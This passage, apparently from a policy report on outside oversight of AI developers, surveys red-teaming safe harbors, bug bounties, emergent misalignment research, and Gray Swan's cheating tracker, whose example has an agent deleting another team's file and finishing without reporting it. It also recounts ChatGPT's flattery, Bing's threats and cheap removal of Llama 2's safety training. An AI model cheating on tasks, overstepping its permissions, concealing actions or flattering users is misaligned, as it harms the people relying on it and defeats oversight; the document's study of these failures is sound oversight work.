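Testing a model this way can break its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) warned that researchers risked lawsuits or the loss of their accounts. It asked companies for a **safe harbor**, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and disclose faults responsibly. More than 350 people signed a letter in support. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared center to pass each report to every affected developer, since a trick that works on one model often works on others. A legislature could write the safe harbor into law, so that a company could not withdraw it from a researcher whose findings were embarrassing.

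Companies also pay outsiders to find faults, through programs called **bug bounties**. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to defeat an experimental filter that was not yet in regular use. More than 300 people held over 300,000 conversations with the system, and Anthropic paid four participants a total of $55,000. Bug bounties can cover unreleased systems, but only those the company chooses. They mostly reward prompts that make a model assist with something harmful, so a person who showed that a model lies to ordinary customers might earn nothing.

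With **open-weight models**, researchers can also retrain a copy, look at its internal workings and repeat each other's experiments. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for instance by saying that AI should enslave people. The team found a weaker effect in Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model whose internal workings other researchers could then study.

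OpenAI investigated the finding and reported that a small amount of further training on good examples largely reversed the effect. Outside researchers had influenced the developer's work on alignment without a regulator. But they could retrain GPT-4o only because OpenAI sold retraining as a service, and results from an open model may not hold for a stronger one inside a company.

For unreleased models, outsiders depend largely on what insiders tell them. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Working with company staff helps researchers know where to look, but readers cannot check the claim themselves.

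### Keeping count of incidents and promises

Watchdogs collect scattered evidence in one place. Since 2020 the AI Incident Database has gathered reports of harm from AI, largely from the news, so that developers and officials can look for repeated failures. It can contain only incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so it would have had no entry for the break-ins by Claude models if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

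Aviation has a better source of information about near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise someone who promptly reports an accidental violation. Congress could offer AI engineers similar terms. The scheme works because NASA does not enforce the rules, and because it receives so many pilots' reports that a single one does not easily identify its author. But there are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers, so a detailed report might immediately identify the company.

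Other watchdogs track what companies have promised. The Midas Project, the nonprofit that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, monitors changes to safety policies. One researcher did most of the work on Zhu's comparison of companies' frameworks. Such work needs few resources because it uses public documents, but it can cover unreleased models only when a company has published something about them. OpenAI rejected the Midas Project's September complaint, and nobody is publicly known to have made the company change a release.

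Measuring models directly gives watchdogs evidence that does not depend on what a company writes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, produced the cheating rates mentioned earlier, which ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

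The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. But a company's name is an unreliable guide, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Each rate is also an average across 25 scenarios. An agent that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the others, would score 0.8 percent, so a customer whose work resembled that scenario could encounter cheating much more often than the score suggests.

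Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, as they can with public tests, but this also stops other researchers from checking whether the questions are fair. They have some reason to want to check, because Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and an OpenAI model has the best score. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy and invites people to report errors, and Anthropic's good results are hard to explain by favoritism toward OpenAI. The results would still be more convincing if a second organisation ran its own private test.

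The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured cheating, but its figures are not directly comparable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. AISI uses another AI to search the records for such actions, and treats the resulting figures as minimums because that AI can miss some.

Gray Swan tests models after release, so a bad score cannot prevent a model's launch. It could affect the next launch if customers start asking for the scores, but Gray Swan's tracker is too new for anyone to know whether they will.

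### Users who noticed first

Ordinary users see more of a released model's behavior than any team of testers, because there are so many of them. In April 2025, people noticed that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and praise bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. The company admitted that some of its testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because other tests and early users' reactions were good. It said it would treat such problems as a reason to block future launches. This is probably the clearest case of the public making a developer correct an alignment fault.

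In November 2022, someone complained on a Microsoft support forum that a test version of Bing's chatbot was rude and had said that reporting it was useless. The complaint had no visible effect, and it is unclear whether anyone who could have acted on it read it. Microsoft announced the new Bing in February 2023, and early users soon met similar hostility. The company limited conversations to five turns only after newspapers had printed the chatbot's threats and declarations of love. The problem had already been public for more than two months, but in February it reached a larger audience.

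Formal complaints are meant to make the outcome depend less on public attention. Anyone can complain to the EU's AI Office, but not anonymously and not about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set the duties of general-purpose model developers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*. A business that builds products on such a model can complain about breaches of those duties through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. So a start-up that builds on a model could complain that its developer had ignored signs of deception, but a customer who had caught the model lying could not use either form. California must accept incident reports from the public, but only about incidents that meet SB 53's narrow definition.

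### Letting citizens write the rules

Developers have also asked the public how a model should behave. The best-documented experiment is *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. It worked in four steps:

1. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the adult population in age, gender, income and region, voted on short rules for a chatbot on the website Polis. They could also propose rules for others to vote on.
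2. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept rules with broad support across different groups of voters, and combined them into a constitution.
4. They trained one model on the public's constitution and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's.

The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's contained more about impartiality and access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution did as well as the other model on tests of language and mathematics, and people who used both found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, but its political leanings were about the same. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude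 3.

In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to rank possible answers to difficult questions, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec. The rankings mostly matched the spec. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some of the spec's wording and declined other changes. Microsoft AI opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six weeks of public comment in September 2026. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the draft forbids models to resist correction or shutdown, or to hide their reasoning from human auditors.

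These exercises influence a model before its release, which the other public channels rarely do. But they change the developer's written aims, which a misaligned model may not pursue. For example, if citizens agree that an agent must never fake a test result, their agreement doesn't make the agent less likely to fake one. The developer also chooses the questions and decides which answers, if any, to adopt.

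### Can scattered critics do the job?

Most outside researchers and members of the public can see only what companies sell or publish, so the most serious failures may stay hidden. Employees are the main exception, so protecting them legally matters more for alignment than adding another public complaint form. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, wants outsiders to see more. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers can develop the missing standards for measuring loss-of-control risk only if they can debate the evidence in public. Her argument is persuasive, but distributed oversight would then depend on companies agreeing to publish that evidence or on a law requiring them to.

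Volunteers also lack money and time, and no charity could search records on the scale that Anthropic did for its own incidents. AI tools narrow the gap somewhat, as Zhu's work with language models suggests, and prizes can attract many people. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million to participants in 19 public contests, who have held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models. But whoever funds the prizes decides what people look for. A government could use fees from large developers to fund less popular work, such as repeating other people's tests.

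Publicity can mislead, too. If each of the 100 observers has a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 percent. Journalists also favor vivid stories, so a false murder tip that ended up as spam may get more coverage than a badly designed reward. Reporters can reduce these errors by reporting the number of runs as well as failures and asking the developer for a reply. A regulator could check an allegation before anyone acts on it, which is one reason to have a regulator as well as critics.

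Open access carries a different danger, because people who want to misuse a model can use the same weights as researchers. In 2023 a team at Palisade Research removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also fared worst on Gray Swan's tracker, although a closed model had the highest cheating rate.

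Researchers can do much alignment work without published weights. Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on OpenAI's computers, where the company could watch for abuse and close an account. Developers could offer the same service for more of their models and give extra access to researchers whose identity and purpose they had checked. Unless someone else decided who qualified, though, developers would be choosing which critics could study their models.
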